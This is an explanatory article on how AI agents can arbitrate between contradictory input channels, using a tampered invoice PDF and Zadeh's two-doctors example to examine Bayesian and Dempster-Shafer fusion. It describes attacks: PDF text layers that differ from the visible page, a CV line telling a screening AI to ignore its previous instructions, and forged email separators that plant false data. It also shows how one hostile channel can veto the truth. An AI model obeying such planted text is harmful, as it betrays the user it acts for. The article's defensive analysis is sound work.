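# How AI agents should arbitrate between input channels that contradict each other

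## What it means for an agent's inputs to contradict each other

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks such as opening web pages, reading files, filling in forms and making payments. It receives information through several channels, such as a screenshot, the code of a web page, a camera or a satellite receiver, and these can contradict each other. Arbitrating between them means deciding what to believe and what to do about it. Engineers and statisticians worked on this problem long before language models existed, mostly to deal with faulty instruments. An agent that reads the open internet also has to deal with people who tamper with its inputs.

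Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's PDF invoice. The agent looks at the image of the page and also extracts the file's text layer, the machine-readable text stored behind the page. The supplier's account number ends in 4417 in the image but in 9052 in the text layer.

Such a file is not hard to make. A PDF stores each character as a numeric code. The font determines which shape appears on the page for that code, while software uses a separate table to look up which letter or digit the code stands for, and the PDF standard doesn't require the two to match. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) catalogued 25 ways to make a page differ from its extracted text, and they list invoices among the documents an attacker might use. In one example, a person sees SAFE and the software extracts FRAUD. They tried all 25 on seven commercial AI services in March 2026.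 Depending on the service, between 12 and 21 of them led to answers based on the extracted text. When Liu and Ming removed the manipulation but left the visible page unchanged, none of 1,260 runs produced the planted answers.

### Broken channels and attacked channels

A *channel* is one path by which information reaches the agent. A *modality* is the form the information takes: text, image or sound. The *source* is whoever is responsible for the content, and *provenance* means where the content came from, above all who could have written or altered it. The number of modalities is a poor guide to the number of independent sources. The invoice gives the agent two channels in two modalities but only one source, since whoever made the file made both the page and the text layer. The invoice's text and the supplier's entry in the payer's own accounts are both text, but a forger who can write the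 invoice probably cannot write to the accounts.

A mismatch can also be innocent. Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that looks for file structures behind their 25 divergences and ran it on 4,722 academic papers. It flagged 6.81 percent of them for fonts without a reliable table mapping codes to characters. All 30 findings they checked by hand were harmless, and most were by-products of academic typesetting software. Such papers look right on the page, but a program can't reliably identify some of the characters.

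A *degraded* channel makes errors because of noise, blockage or a fault, and those errors don't depend on what the agent is about to do. A smudged digit on a scanned invoice almost never turns the supplier's account number into a thief's. An engineer can measure the *reliability* of a degraded channel by comparing many past reports with the truth. An *attacked* channel can be wrong only once, when the error most benefits the attacker. Its past record is weak evidence that the next report is correct, because an attacker may leave a thousand invoices alone and alter the next one. If the agent sees only that 4417 and 9052 differ, it can't tell whether the cause is degradation or an attack.

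### Truth, authority and action

The conflict over the invoice raises three questions. The first is the factual question of which account belongs to the supplier. The second is whether the agent may take instructions from anything written in the file or only from the user's request. The third is what the agent should do while it is still unsure.

Evidence can settle whether a claim is true, at least in principle, but an instruction is neither true nor false, so the agent has to judge whether it has authority. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, imagine a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary, the sentence is something to summarize. If the user said to do whatever the document asks, the agent should send the report. The agent can't distinguish these cases by inspecting the document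 more closely, because the difference is in what the user asked for. Trusting the sender isn't enough either, since a colleague who emails the agent may deserve belief without having the right to redirect it.

*Indirect prompt injection* exploits this gap. An attacker who cannot reach the agent directly plants instructions in material the agent will read, hoping they will replace the user's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's AI system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Under the definition in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), this is an attack because the text influences the agent although its source has no legitimate authority to direct it. *Cross-modal*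 prompt injection does the same through an image, a sound, or several modalities together.

According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, attackers can use data to steer language models because the models combine the data channel and the instruction channel. David C goes further, saying that inside the model there are only tokens, the fragments of text it processes, and a prediction of the next one. Developers can train a model to give some tokens priority, or they can mark where outside material begins, but the underlying mechanism still does not distinguish instructions from data.

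An agent that refuses planted instructions can still accept planted data as true. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, built attacks that leave the user's task in place and corrupt the data the agent needs for it. In one, the attacker sends an email whose body contains the punctuation that normally separates one message record from the next, followed by a false sender's name. The mail software treats all of this as the body of one email, but the language model reads the part after the punctuation as a second email from someone the user knows. Planted data succeeded in up to 50 percent of trials against leading agent defenses that had cut the success rate of planted instructions to between 0 and 0.7 percent. Choi and colleagues count both planted instructions and planted data as indirect prompt injection, though most research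 under that name concerns instructions.

Ignoring everything from outside would stop both attacks, but it would also prevent most useful work, since the agent has to read the invoice to pay it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defenses and found that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full. A defense can score well on those tasks by suppressing what the agent reads. They then tested eight defenses on tasks where the agent must act on what it finds, and none was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time.

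What the agent should do while unsure depends on the consequences of each option as well as on what it believes. It could pay, hold the payment, or ask someone to call the supplier on a number already on file. Being 90 percent sure is plenty when choosing a restaurant, but far too little when making a transfer that nobody can reverse.

### What one report is worth

Probability theory has a standard method for weighing a report. It starts from the odds on a claim before the report arrives and multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. This is Bayes' theorem in odds form:

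odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Let A be the claim that the supplier has moved to a new account. Suppose that, from experience, the payer puts the odds of such a move at 1 to 19, a probability of 5 percent. A channel that is 99 percent accurate reports A with probability 0.99 if A is true and 0.01 if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 99 to 1. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 99 to 19 after the report, a probability of about 84 percent.

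A second report multiplies the odds again only if the channels are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the truth is fixed, an error in one channel makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* describes sources of this kind as each tuned to its own item of information and unaffected by what the others report. If two such channels each multiply the odds by 99, together they multiply them by 9,801. Two photocopies of one forged letter are not independent, so together they provide no more evidence than the letter itself.

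Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an attacker controls the channel, and that under the attacker's control it always reports A. In the other 90 percent of cases it works as before. The likelihood ratio of a report of A becomes:

(0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1) = 0.991 / 0.109 ≈ 9.1

The report's likelihood ratio has dropped from 99 to 1 to about 9 to 1. Applied to the supplier's account, this puts the odds that the supplier has moved at 9.1 to 19, a probability of 32 percent. The same report gave a probability of 84 percent before the drop, but the agent should now think it more likely than not that the supplier has not moved.

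Of the 0.109 in the denominator, 0.1 comes from the chance that the attacker controls the channel. The other 0.009 is honest error, and a sharper image or a more careful reading of the file shrinks only that part. With no honest error, the ratio would be 1 / 0.1, or 10 to 1. In general, if the attacker controls the channel with probability *a*, the ratio for a report of A can never exceed 1/*a*, however clear the report looks, because a forged report can look just as clear.

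| Chance that an attacker controls the channel | Ratio if 99% accurate | Ratio if 99.99% accurate | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99 | 9,999 | none |
| 0.1% | 90 | 909 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 10% | 9.1 | 9.99 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.97 | 2.00 | 2 |

The same arithmetic applies to testimony in court. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, separates the evidence from a witness's report of it, which may be mistaken or fabricated. It defines a kind of "lie factor" as the probability that the witness reports evidence that does not exist, divided by the probability that the witness reports evidence that does. In the invoice example, the evidence is what an untampered channel would have shown, and the lie factor is 0.1, so the ceiling is 1/0.1, or 10 to 1.

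The ceiling applies only to the report that the attacker wants to make. Under the same assumptions, a report that the supplier has *not* moved keeps its full 99 to 1, because the attacker would never have sent it. So the agent needs some idea of who gains from each answer. A patient attacker could weaken this asymmetry by sending true reports for a while. The 10 percent is the least certain number in the calculation. It can't be estimated from a log of past errors, because it depends on who can write to the channel and what they stand to gain, and it presumably rises with the size of the invoice.

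The agent could read the channel again. If honest errors are independent from one reading to the next, two readings of A that agree bring the ratio to 9.8, but a hundred that all agree bring it down to about 4. This is because an honest channel with a 1 percent error rate would probably have made at least one error in a hundred readings, while the attacker's channel would not.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works out this effect for hidden failures in general. One example is a laboratory test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. The test is wrong 30 percent of the time, and 1 percent of pots come from workshops whose methods make the test come out positive for Britain nine times in ten, regardless of origin. Confidence in a British origin peaks after five positive results in a row, then falls back towards 50 percent with further positives,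 because it becomes more likely that the pot came from one of these workshops. The paper applies the same model to police line-ups. Suppose the odds of guilt start even, and 1 percent of line-ups are so badly run that witnesses pick the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. Then no number of unanimous witnesses makes guilt 95 percent certain.

A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, also titled *Too good to be true*, described the line-up result as hard to believe and suggested that it depended heavily on an assumption of independence. The result does depend on the model's assumptions that a bad line-up affects every witness at once and is completely uninformative. Gunn and colleagues note that if a bad line-up still carried a little information, confidence would dip and then climb again towards certainty. An attacker who fully controls a channel is close to the completely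 uninformative case, since the reports then carry no information about the truth. The ceiling on a single report requires a weaker assumption, that there is some chance the report would have come out as A anyway.

The ceiling also limits how far a better reading of the file can reduce the expected loss from paying. Suppose the invoice is for 10,000 dollars and the odds before the report were even. If the odds that the account is correct are now 99 to 1, the expected loss from paying a wrong account is 100 dollars. At 9.1 to 1 it is about 990 dollars, and a flawless reading of the file would reduce it only to about 910. A phone call to the supplier costs a few dollars and uses a channel that whoever wrote the PDF probably cannot tamper with.

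### Eight cases

Real conflicts are harder than this one because several channels report at once and nobody supplies the 10 percent. Eight cases illustrate different parts of the difficulty. The first is Zadeh's thought experiment about two doctors, which criticizes Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of combining evidence that lets a source report "don't know", by showing that a respected formula can turn strong disagreement into near-certainty. The second applies later theorists' rules to the same two doctors to test whether a better formula is enough. The third is an airliner accident in which sensors agreed and were wrong, with no attacker involved. The fourth is an attack on a self-driving car's position estimate that exploits how a working fusion system combines its inputs. The fifth is a set of experiments on vision-language models, which take images as well as text, showing what current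 AI does without a given formula. The sixth is a group of attacks that plant one instruction in two channels, exploiting the assumption that the channels are independent. The last two are defenses. One compares the screen with the page's code before the agent acts, and the other limits what a channel can cause according to who could have written it.

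## Zadeh's two doctors and Dempster's rule of combination

Multiplying odds by a likelihood ratio requires a probability for every possibility, which a source often can't supply. For example, a blurred screenshot may show that an account number ends in either 4417 or 4411, but not which. *Dempster-Shafer theory*, or evidence theory, lets a source report just that, and it includes a formula for combining reports from several sources. In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh, the engineer who founded fuzzy set theory, criticized the formula with an example in which it turns two doctors' strong disagreement into certainty. Theorists still argue about whether the formula or the example is at fault. An attacker who tampers with an agent's inputs can produce the same effect on purpose.

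### Belief, plausibility and "don't know"

The theory began in statistics with Dempster (1967), *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, which studied cases where the probability of each outcome is known but an outcome may fit several answers. Suppose someone draws one of three envelopes at random. One holds an invoice for account A, another holds one for account B, and the third is sealed and could hold either. The setup establishes only that the probability of having drawn an invoice for A is at least 1/3 and at most 2/3. Dempster called such bounds lower and upper probabilities and gave a rule for combining them across sources.

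Glenn Shafer turned this into a general theory in his 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) describes renaming the lower probabilities "degrees of belief" and applying them where no statistical model exists. One application used hints from the ceiling, the crawl space and the neighbors to work out which of two rooms was the original part of a Kansas house. AI researchers took up the theory in 1981 to handle uncertainty in expert systems, programs meant to reason like specialists.

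An analysis starts with a *frame of discernment*, a list of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. For a patient, the list might be meningitis, concussion and brain tumor. A *mass function*, written m, distributes a total weight of 1 over sets of these hypotheses. Mass on the set {meningitis, concussion} is evidence that the patient has one of those two, without favoring either. The empty set gets zero mass.

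Two further quantities follow from the masses. The *belief* in a claim A is the weight that definitely supports it, and its *plausibility* is the weight that doesn't rule it out:

Bel(A) = sum of m(X) over every set X that lies inside A

Pl(A) = sum of m(X) over every set X that overlaps A

Suppose a scan assigns a mass of 0.5 to tumor, 0.2 to {meningitis, concussion} and 0.3 to the whole frame. Belief in a tumor is 0.5, and its plausibility is 0.8 because the 0.3 on the whole frame is also compatible with a tumor. Belief in meningitis is 0 because no mass is assigned to meningitis alone, but its plausibility is 0.5.

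This notation separates "don't know" from "equally likely". A doctor who has not examined the patient puts all the mass on the whole frame, so each disease has belief 0 and plausibility 1. A doctor with good evidence that the three diseases are equally common in such patients puts 1/3 on each, so belief and plausibility are both 1/3. With a single probability per disease, the first doctor would usually also assign 1/3 to each, and the two doctors would look the same. The first doctor's 1/3 would also depend on how the diseases are listed. Splitting "tumor" into "benign tumor" and "malignant tumor" would lower the probability of meningitis from 1/3 to 1/4 without any new evidence. The first doctor's belief and plausibility for meningitis stay at 0 and 1 after the split.

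### How Dempster's rule works

*Dempster's rule* combines two mass functions, m₁ and m₂. It multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and gives the product to whatever hypotheses the two sets have in common. If they have none in common, the product is contradictory. The total weight of the contradictory products is the *degree of conflict*, K. The rule discards this weight and divides everything else by 1 − K, so that the masses add up to 1 again:

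m(A) = [sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs whose overlap is A] / (1 − K)

K = sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs with no overlap

The rule gives sensible results in easy cases. Suppose two independent witnesses are each 90 percent reliable, and both report that the supplier's account ends in 4417. Each puts 0.9 on 4417 and 0.1 on "don't know". The reports don't conflict, so K is 0. The only product that doesn't support 4417 is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the combined belief in 4417 is 0.99. Shafer found the same calculation in the work of George Hooper, a seventeenth-century bishop who wrote about the credibility of testimony.

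The order of combination doesn't affect the result, and neither does a source that provides no information. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* (Tchamova and Dezert, 2012) points out that if K is exactly 1, the formula becomes 0/0 and gives no answer. The invoice whose page shows 4417 and whose text layer contains 9052 would cause this if each channel put all its mass on its own number.

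Like the multiplication of likelihood ratios, Dempster's rule needs independent sources. Shafer required them to rest on "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". Daniel points out in *Several Notes on Belief Combination* that sources can be independent even when their reports are similar. A weather forecast, a postcard and a press photograph might all indicate that the sun shone on Brest on April 1, 1910, and still be independent. A program therefore can't test sources for independence by comparing their reports, and needs information about how each report was produced.

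The division by 1 − K is easiest to justify with Shafer's picture of a mass function as a coded message. Someone encodes a true statement using a code picked at random with known probabilities. An observer sees the message but not which code was used, so each possible meaning gets the probability of the code that would produce it. If two such messages are encoded independently, some pairs of codes would make the two statements contradict each other. Since both statements are true, the senders cannot have used those pairs, so the observer should drop them and rescale the rest. The argument works only if both statements are true.

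### The two doctors

Zadeh's example first appeared in a 1979 Berkeley memo. Two doctors examine a patient and agree that the cause is meningitis, concussion or a brain tumor. The first doctor gives meningitis 0.99 and tumor 0.01. The second gives concussion 0.99 and tumor 0.01. There are four products:

| | Second doctor: concussion, 0.99 | Second doctor: tumor, 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First doctor: meningitis, 0.99 | 0.9801, contradictory | 0.0099, contradictory |
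| First doctor: tumor, 0.01 | 0.0099, contradictory | 0.0001, tumor |

The contradictory products add up to K = 0.9999. Only 0.0001 is left, all of it on the tumor, and dividing by 1 − K gives:

m(tumor) = 0.0001 / 0.0001 = 1

Both doctors thought a tumor very unlikely, but Dempster's rule assigns it a belief of 1. The result would be the same if each had put the chance of a tumor at one in a million. K would be even closer to 1, but a tumor would still be the only diagnosis that both doctors considered possible.

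In *Reviews of Books*, an assessment of Shafer's book for AI Magazine, Zadeh (1984) called the theory an important and useful extension of probability but objected that rescaling "suppresses an important aspect of the experts opinion". In his example, a defense minister asks a group of experts where a foreign submarine is hiding. Some name an area, and others answer that there is no submarine. Rescaling ignores the experts who deny that it exists. If nine out of ten deny it and the tenth places it in the harbor, rescaling raises the average support for the harbor from 10 percent to 100 percent.

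Two years later, Zadeh (1986) recast the theory as looking things up in a database, in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*. Each expert's answer is an entry that may contain several possible locations. Belief measures how many entries certainly satisfy a query, and plausibility measures how many possibly do. In these terms, the minister's difficulty is deciding what to do with the empty entries. A program that silently drops them reports a percentage of a much smaller group than the minister asked about.

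### Is the rule wrong, or are the inputs?

Ordinary probability gives the same answer as Dempster's rule here. Suppose the three diseases were equally likely before the examination and the doctors saw independent evidence. Bayes' theorem then multiplies their probabilities for each disease and rescales the results. Meningitis gets 0.99 × 0, concussion gets 0 × 0.99, and the tumor gets 0.01 × 0.01, which rescales to 1. A different prior wouldn't change this, because two of the three products would still be zero. Zadeh's example is therefore no reason to prefer Bayes' theorem to Dempster's rule. In other cases, the two methods give different answers when the prior is informative, as Dezert, Tchamova and Han note in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*. If both doctors have already allowed for how common each disease is, multiplying their opinions counts that information twice,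 and Bayes' theorem corrects for this while Dempster's rule does not.

What drives the result is the zeros. The first doctor gives concussion no chance at all, and the second does the same to meningitis. Statisticians usually advise against assigning a probability of exactly 0 to anything that could conceivably happen, and a small change to the example shows why. Let each doctor move a little probability from the favored diagnosis to the one the other doctor favors, keeping the tumor at 0.01:

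| Chance each doctor leaves for the other's diagnosis | Combined probability of a tumor | Combined probability of meningitis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 34% | 33% |
| 0.001 | 4.8% | 48% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 50% |

The combined probability of a tumor is 100 percent if each doctor considers the other's main diagnosis impossible, but under 5 percent if each gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance. Concussion and meningitis come out equally probable in both cases. Few doctors could say whether they meant "impossible" or "one in a thousand", and the 100 percent result comes from treating their rough opinions as exact.

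In a related defense of the rule, Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the fault lay in Zadeh's model, which treats both doctors as fully reliable. Daniel develops this defense by separating several cases. If both doctors are completely reliable and independent, the tumor is the right conclusion, because one doctor has excluded concussion and the other has excluded meningitis, so only the tumor remains. If the doctors are only partly reliable, they may have excluded the wrong diagnoses, and the rule's answer is unjustified.

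A third possibility is that the doctors are reliable but the numbers misstate their views. Daniel supposes that the doctor who favors concussion meant 0.89 for concussion, 0.01 for a tumor and 0.10 for "don't know", and that the other meant 0.80 for meningitis, 0.01 for a tumor, 0.05 for "meningitis or tumor" and 0.14 for "don't know". K is still high, at about 0.77, but Dempster's rule now gives 0.550 to concussion, 0.353 to meningitis and only 0.013 to the tumor, with the rest on sets of more than one disease. Shafer's book had already offered discounting, a systematic way of moving mass to "don't know" when a source is doubtful.

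This defense is logically sound, but it requires whoever uses the rule to know in advance that the sources are reliable, and the conflict itself is evidence that they are not. In the coded-message picture, two truthful doctors with these opinions would produce compatible statements only once in 10,000 times. If the chance that one of them is wrong is much greater than that, as it is for real doctors, a mistake explains the conflict better than a tumor does. Dempster's rule leaves out this comparison because it assumes that both reports are true.

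Philippe Smets, a Belgian researcher trained in medicine, attributed the problem to the closed list of diseases. Shafer recalls that Smets "shied away from the normalization step". Without that step, combining the two doctors' opinions assigns 0.0001 to the tumor and 0.9999 to the empty set, which Smets took to mean that the true answer might not be on the list. The patient may have something neither doctor considered, just as the right account number may be neither of the two on the invoice. Leaving the conflict visible is clearly better than hiding it. But the empty set would also get 0.9999 if the list were complete and one doctor had made a mistake, so an agent can't use that number to tell a missing hypothesis from a bad source.

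Zadeh's frame also allows the patient only one disease. If meningitis and concussion could occur together, the product of 0.9801 would count as support for that combination instead of as conflict. K would drop to 0.0198, and the rule would assign 99.99 percent of the belief to the patient having both. Whether that is more sensible depends on the medical facts. This change isn't possible for the invoice, since the supplier has only one account.

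### A conflict too small to notice

A low K does not make Dempster's rule safe, though many engineers concluded that it does. Tchamova and Dezert built an example to show this. In a medical version with particular numbers, the first doctor gives meningitis 0.6 and "meningitis or concussion" 0.4. The second gives "meningitis or concussion" 0.5, tumor 0.1 and "don't know" 0.4. The only contradictory products involve the second doctor's 0.1 for a tumor, so K is just 0.1. The remaining products give meningitis 0.54 and "meningitis or concussion" 0.36. Dividing by 0.9 turns these into 0.6 and 0.4, the same values the first doctor gave.

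The second doctor has had no effect, despite giving a tumor some chance. Changing the numbers doesn't help. If the second doctor gives a tumor 0.95 and leaves the other 0.05 on "don't know", K rises to 0.95 and the result is still the first doctor's opinion. Tchamova and Dezert call this the dictatorial power of a source.

Tchamova and Dezert also consider the best defense of the result, which is that the second doctor adds nothing once the first has ruled out a tumor. The rest of the second doctor's opinion amounts to "meningitis or concussion", which is no information about a patient who must have one or the other. They answer that the first doctor ruled out a tumor on partial knowledge, and that Dempster's rule treats this as a fact that nobody else's evidence can revise.

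In *On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Dezert, Wang and Tchamova address the same question of whether a source's assertion that the truth lies in some set is an absolute truth or only the best conclusion from what the source has seen so far. They argue that Shafer's rule requires the first reading, while people who pool evidence normally expect the second. They conclude that the rule suits only certain situations, which theorists have yet to identify clearly. Daniel would say these are situations where the sources are independent and fully reliable, so the two sides disagree less about when to use the rule than their language suggests.

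Some of the critics' claims go too far, including Tchamova and Dezert's claim to have proved that the whole theory contradicts itself. They argue that it lets one source overrule another but gives no answer when two sources together rule out every possibility. A method can be consistent and still give no answer when its premises are inconsistent. Bayes' theorem, for example, gives none when the evidence is impossible under every hypothesis.

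Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the matter with an electrical circuit. They used a version of the example with 0.9 and 0.1, and represented each disease with a light-emitting diode. One branch of the circuit sent 32.5 milliamps through the meningitis diode and 3.6 through the tumor diode, and the other sent the same currents through the concussion and tumor diodes. In a simulation with both branches on, meningitis and concussion each received about 45 percent of the current and the tumor about 10 percent. They took this as evidence that nature does not combine sources as Dempster's rule does. But currents from two branches add up, so the design guaranteed an average. The circuit can't show how to combine two medical opinions, and neither can a pair of colored filters in front of a lamp, which would favor the opposite conclusion. If one filter passes red and a little blue, and the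 other passes green and a little blue, only blue light gets through both.

### One source can veto the truth

Both sides of the dispute accept that if one source gives a hypothesis zero plausibility, its combined plausibility is zero, whatever the other sources report. Every product that could support the hypothesis has a factor of zero, so a single source can *veto* any hypothesis on the list.

Among honest doctors this is a modelling problem that more careful opinions would largely fix, but an attacker has no reason to be careful. Suppose two honest channels each put 0.9 on account A, which is correct, and 0.1 on account B, while an attacker controls a third channel and puts 1.0 on B. The product for A is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the product for B is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01, so K is 0.99. The rule discards the honest channels' support for A, keeps only the 0.1 that each gave B, and returns B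 with certainty.

More honest channels don't help against a veto, though they help a great deal against anything short of one:

| Mass the attacker puts on B, with the rest on A | Belief in B with two honest channels | Belief in B with ten honest channels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10% | under 0.0001% |
| 0.99 | 55% | under 0.0001% |
| 0.999 | 92.5% | under 0.0001% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Software easily produces a mass of exactly 1.0. A program that extracts text from a PDF typically returns one string, with no alternatives and no estimate of its own errors. A designer who translates that string directly into a mass function puts all the mass on one account number. Whoever wrote the file then has a veto over the other channels, without having to hack the fusion formula.

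Designers can remove the veto by limiting how certain any channel may be. The ceiling from the supplier example bases this limit on the chance that an attacker controls the channel. If that chance is 10 percent, a report of B can multiply the odds on B by at most 10. Starting from even odds, two honest channels at 9 to 1 make the odds 81 to 1 in favor of A. The attacked channel can then reduce them only to 81 to 10, so A still has a probability of about 89 percent. The limit fails if the channel supplies its own confidence, because the attacker then sets that number too.

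Changing the combination rule doesn't necessarily stop one source from vetoing a hypothesis either. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk, 2025) proposes replacing Dempster's rule with possibility theory, which rates how possible each hypothesis is. The paper's version keeps the smaller of two sources' ratings. It reports that meningitis and concussion both remain fully possible for Zadeh's patient, with the tumor at 0.01. But it also lists the second doctor's rating for meningitis as 0, so the combined rating should be 0 too. Applied as written, the rule eliminates meningitis and concussion and leaves only the tumor, just as Dempster's does.

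An attacker can rule out an option without sounding certain. In Tchamova and Dezert's example, the first doctor put 0.6 on one disease and 0.4 on a choice of two, and eliminated the third by leaving it out. An attacker who wants an agent to reject account C can likewise put 0.6 on A and 0.4 on "A or B". Suppose ten honest channels then each put 0.9 on C and 0.1 on "don't know". All the support for C contradicts the attacker, so the rule discards it. Only the attacker's masses remain, each multiplied by the ten "don't know" masses, and rescaling returns them to 0.6 and 0.4.

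K would be very close to 1 in that case, and Bychkova and colleagues sensibly recommend showing it to the user as a warning of corrupted data or disagreement instead of dividing it away. But relying on K this way can produce false alarms and miss real problems. Two channels that each spread their mass evenly over the same ten account numbers agree perfectly, yet K is 0.9, because a number drawn from one list differs from a number drawn from the other nine times out of ten. In the low-conflict example, one source overruled another with K at only 0.1. K also doesn't show which source to distrust, since it would still be 0.9999 if the two doctors swapped opinions.

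## The two doctors under other combination rules

Dempster's rule discards the 0.9999 of weight on which Zadeh's two doctors contradict each other. Some alternative rules return that weight to the doctors' own diagnoses, others move it to "don't know", and one keeps it separate as a warning. Most of these rules avoid the conclusion that the patient has a tumor, but several fail in new ways when one source is hostile. The repair that works best, discounting, requires a figure for how much to trust each source, which has to come from outside the formula.

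### What each rule does with the conflict

The oldest repair is *discounting*, from Shafer's 1976 book. It keeps Dempster's rule but weakens each report before combining them. A source with reliability r keeps the fraction r of each of its masses, and the remaining 1 − r moves to the whole frame, which represents "don't know". Denœux (2007) points out in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* that discounting leaves a fully reliable source's report unchanged and moves all of a completely unreliable source's mass to the whole frame.

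If both doctors have a reliability of 0.9, the first doctor's opinion becomes 0.891 for meningitis, 0.009 for a tumor and 0.1 for "don't know". The second doctor's 0.1 for "don't know" is compatible with meningitis, so meningitis now gets a product of 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891. The products that support a tumor add up to only 0.0019. After rescaling, meningitis and concussion have 0.469 each and the tumor has 0.010.

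The other repairs change the rule. In 1987 Ronald Yager proposed moving the whole conflict to "don't know". A year later Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed that if one source reports X and the other reports an incompatible Y, the evidence still supports "X or Y". Smets left the conflict on the empty set. Florentin Smarandache and Jean Dezert's PCR5, the fifth "proportional conflict redistribution" rule, splits each contradictory product between the two hypotheses that produced it, in proportion to their masses. Catherine Murphy's 2000 method averages the sources and then combines the average with itself by Dempster's rule, once for two sources and twice for three.

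In the table, N(A) is the sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs of sets X and Y whose intersection is A, and K is again the degree of conflict.

| Rule | Formula | Idea | Result for the two doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dempster | m(A) = N(A) / (1 − K) | Both sources are right | Tumor 1 |
| Discounting to 0.9, then Dempster | m′(A) = r × m(A), with 1 − r added to "don't know" | Either source may be uninformative | Meningitis 0.469, concussion 0.469, tumor 0.010, don't know 0.053 |
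| Yager | m(A) = N(A), with K added to "don't know" | Conflict is ignorance | Tumor 0.0001, don't know 0.9999 |
| Dubois and Prade | m(A) = N(A) + sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over contradictory pairs where "X or Y" is A | If two sources clash, one of them is right | Meningitis or concussion 0.9801, meningitis or tumor 0.0099, concussion or tumor 0.0099, tumor 0.0001 |
| Smets | m(A) = N(A), m(empty set) = K | The answer may not be on the list | Empty set 0.9999, tumor 0.0001 |
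| PCR5 | m(A) = N(A) + sum, over each Y that contradicts A, of m₁(A)² × m₂(Y) / (m₁(A) + m₂(Y)) and the same term with the sources swapped | Each side gets back its share of the conflict | Meningitis 0.49985, concussion 0.49985, tumor 0.0003 |
| Murphy | Average the sources, then apply Dempster's rule to copies of the average | No single source can rule anything out | Meningitis 0.4999, concussion 0.4999, tumor 0.0002 |

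PCR5 splits the largest contradictory product, 0.9801, equally between meningitis and concussion because it comes from 0.99 for each. The product of 0.99 for meningitis and 0.01 for a tumor is 0.0099, and 99 percent of that goes to meningitis.

An agent that has to act also needs probabilities, and two of the repairs fail at this step. Smets's method for calculating them, which Denœux sets out, removes the empty set, rescales the rest, and divides the mass on each set equally among its members. Applied to the result of Smets's combination rule, it puts the probability of a tumor back at 100 percent. Leaving the conflict on the empty set therefore helps only if a person or program checks it before the decision. With Yager's result, the same method divides 0.9999 equally among the three diseases and gives the remaining 0.0001 to the tumor, making it the most probable at 33.34 percent, against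 33.33 percent for each of the others. Dubois and Prade's rule does better, with 49.5 percent each for meningitis and concussion and 1 percent for the tumor, which is exactly the average of the two doctors' opinions.

Aragão and Alcântara (2024), in *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem*, complain that each proportional redistribution rule is ad hoc, made for a particular situation. They try their own replacement on the example in which one doctor's opinion had no effect. The combined numbers change, but a disease that the first doctor ruled out still gets zero. Denœux mentions that one can instead respond to a large conflict by looking for its cause and revising the assumptions behind the analysis. A hospital with time for another scan can do this, but an agent that handles thousands of invoices an hour can do it only for the few that it sets aside.

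### Evidence counted twice

Zadeh's doctors disagree, but Dempster's rule can also go wrong when reports agree. If two reports rest on the same evidence, the rule counts that evidence twice. Denœux observes that the overlap is often almost impossible to describe mathematically.

Denœux's *cautious rule* is meant for this situation. Suppose a report puts 1 − w on account A and w on "don't know", so that a smaller w means stronger evidence. Two such reports combine as follows:

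Dempster's rule: w = w₁ × w₂

Cautious rule: w = the smaller of w₁ and w₂

For the two witnesses who each put 0.9 on the supplier's account, w is 0.1. The cautious rule keeps w at 0.1, so belief stays at 0.9 instead of rising to 0.99. If the second witness only repeated what the first had said, 0.9 is the right answer. More complicated mass functions break down into simple components of this kind, and the rule takes the smaller weight for each.

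The cautious rule requires every source to leave some mass on "don't know". Denœux argues that nearly all real beliefs should do so anyway. Even the belief that a coin lands heads half the time assumes a perfectly balanced coin, and no real coin is perfectly balanced. Zadeh's doctors leave nothing on "don't know", so the rule cannot use their opinions as they stand. Once their opinions are discounted to 0.9, the rule gives meningitis and concussion 0.471 each and the tumor 0.005. That is about half the tumor's value under Dempster's rule, because the cautious rule counts the two doctors' small suspicions of a tumor only once.

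The cautious rule is a poor defense against an attacker. Ten independent witnesses who each put 0.9 on account A produce a belief of 0.9, the same as one witness. An attacker who backs account B therefore only has to put more on B than any single honest channel puts on A, however many honest channels there are. Denœux intends the rule for sources that are reliable but overlapping, and offers a second rule for unreliable sources, which keeps "X or Y" when they disagree.

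### One hostile source

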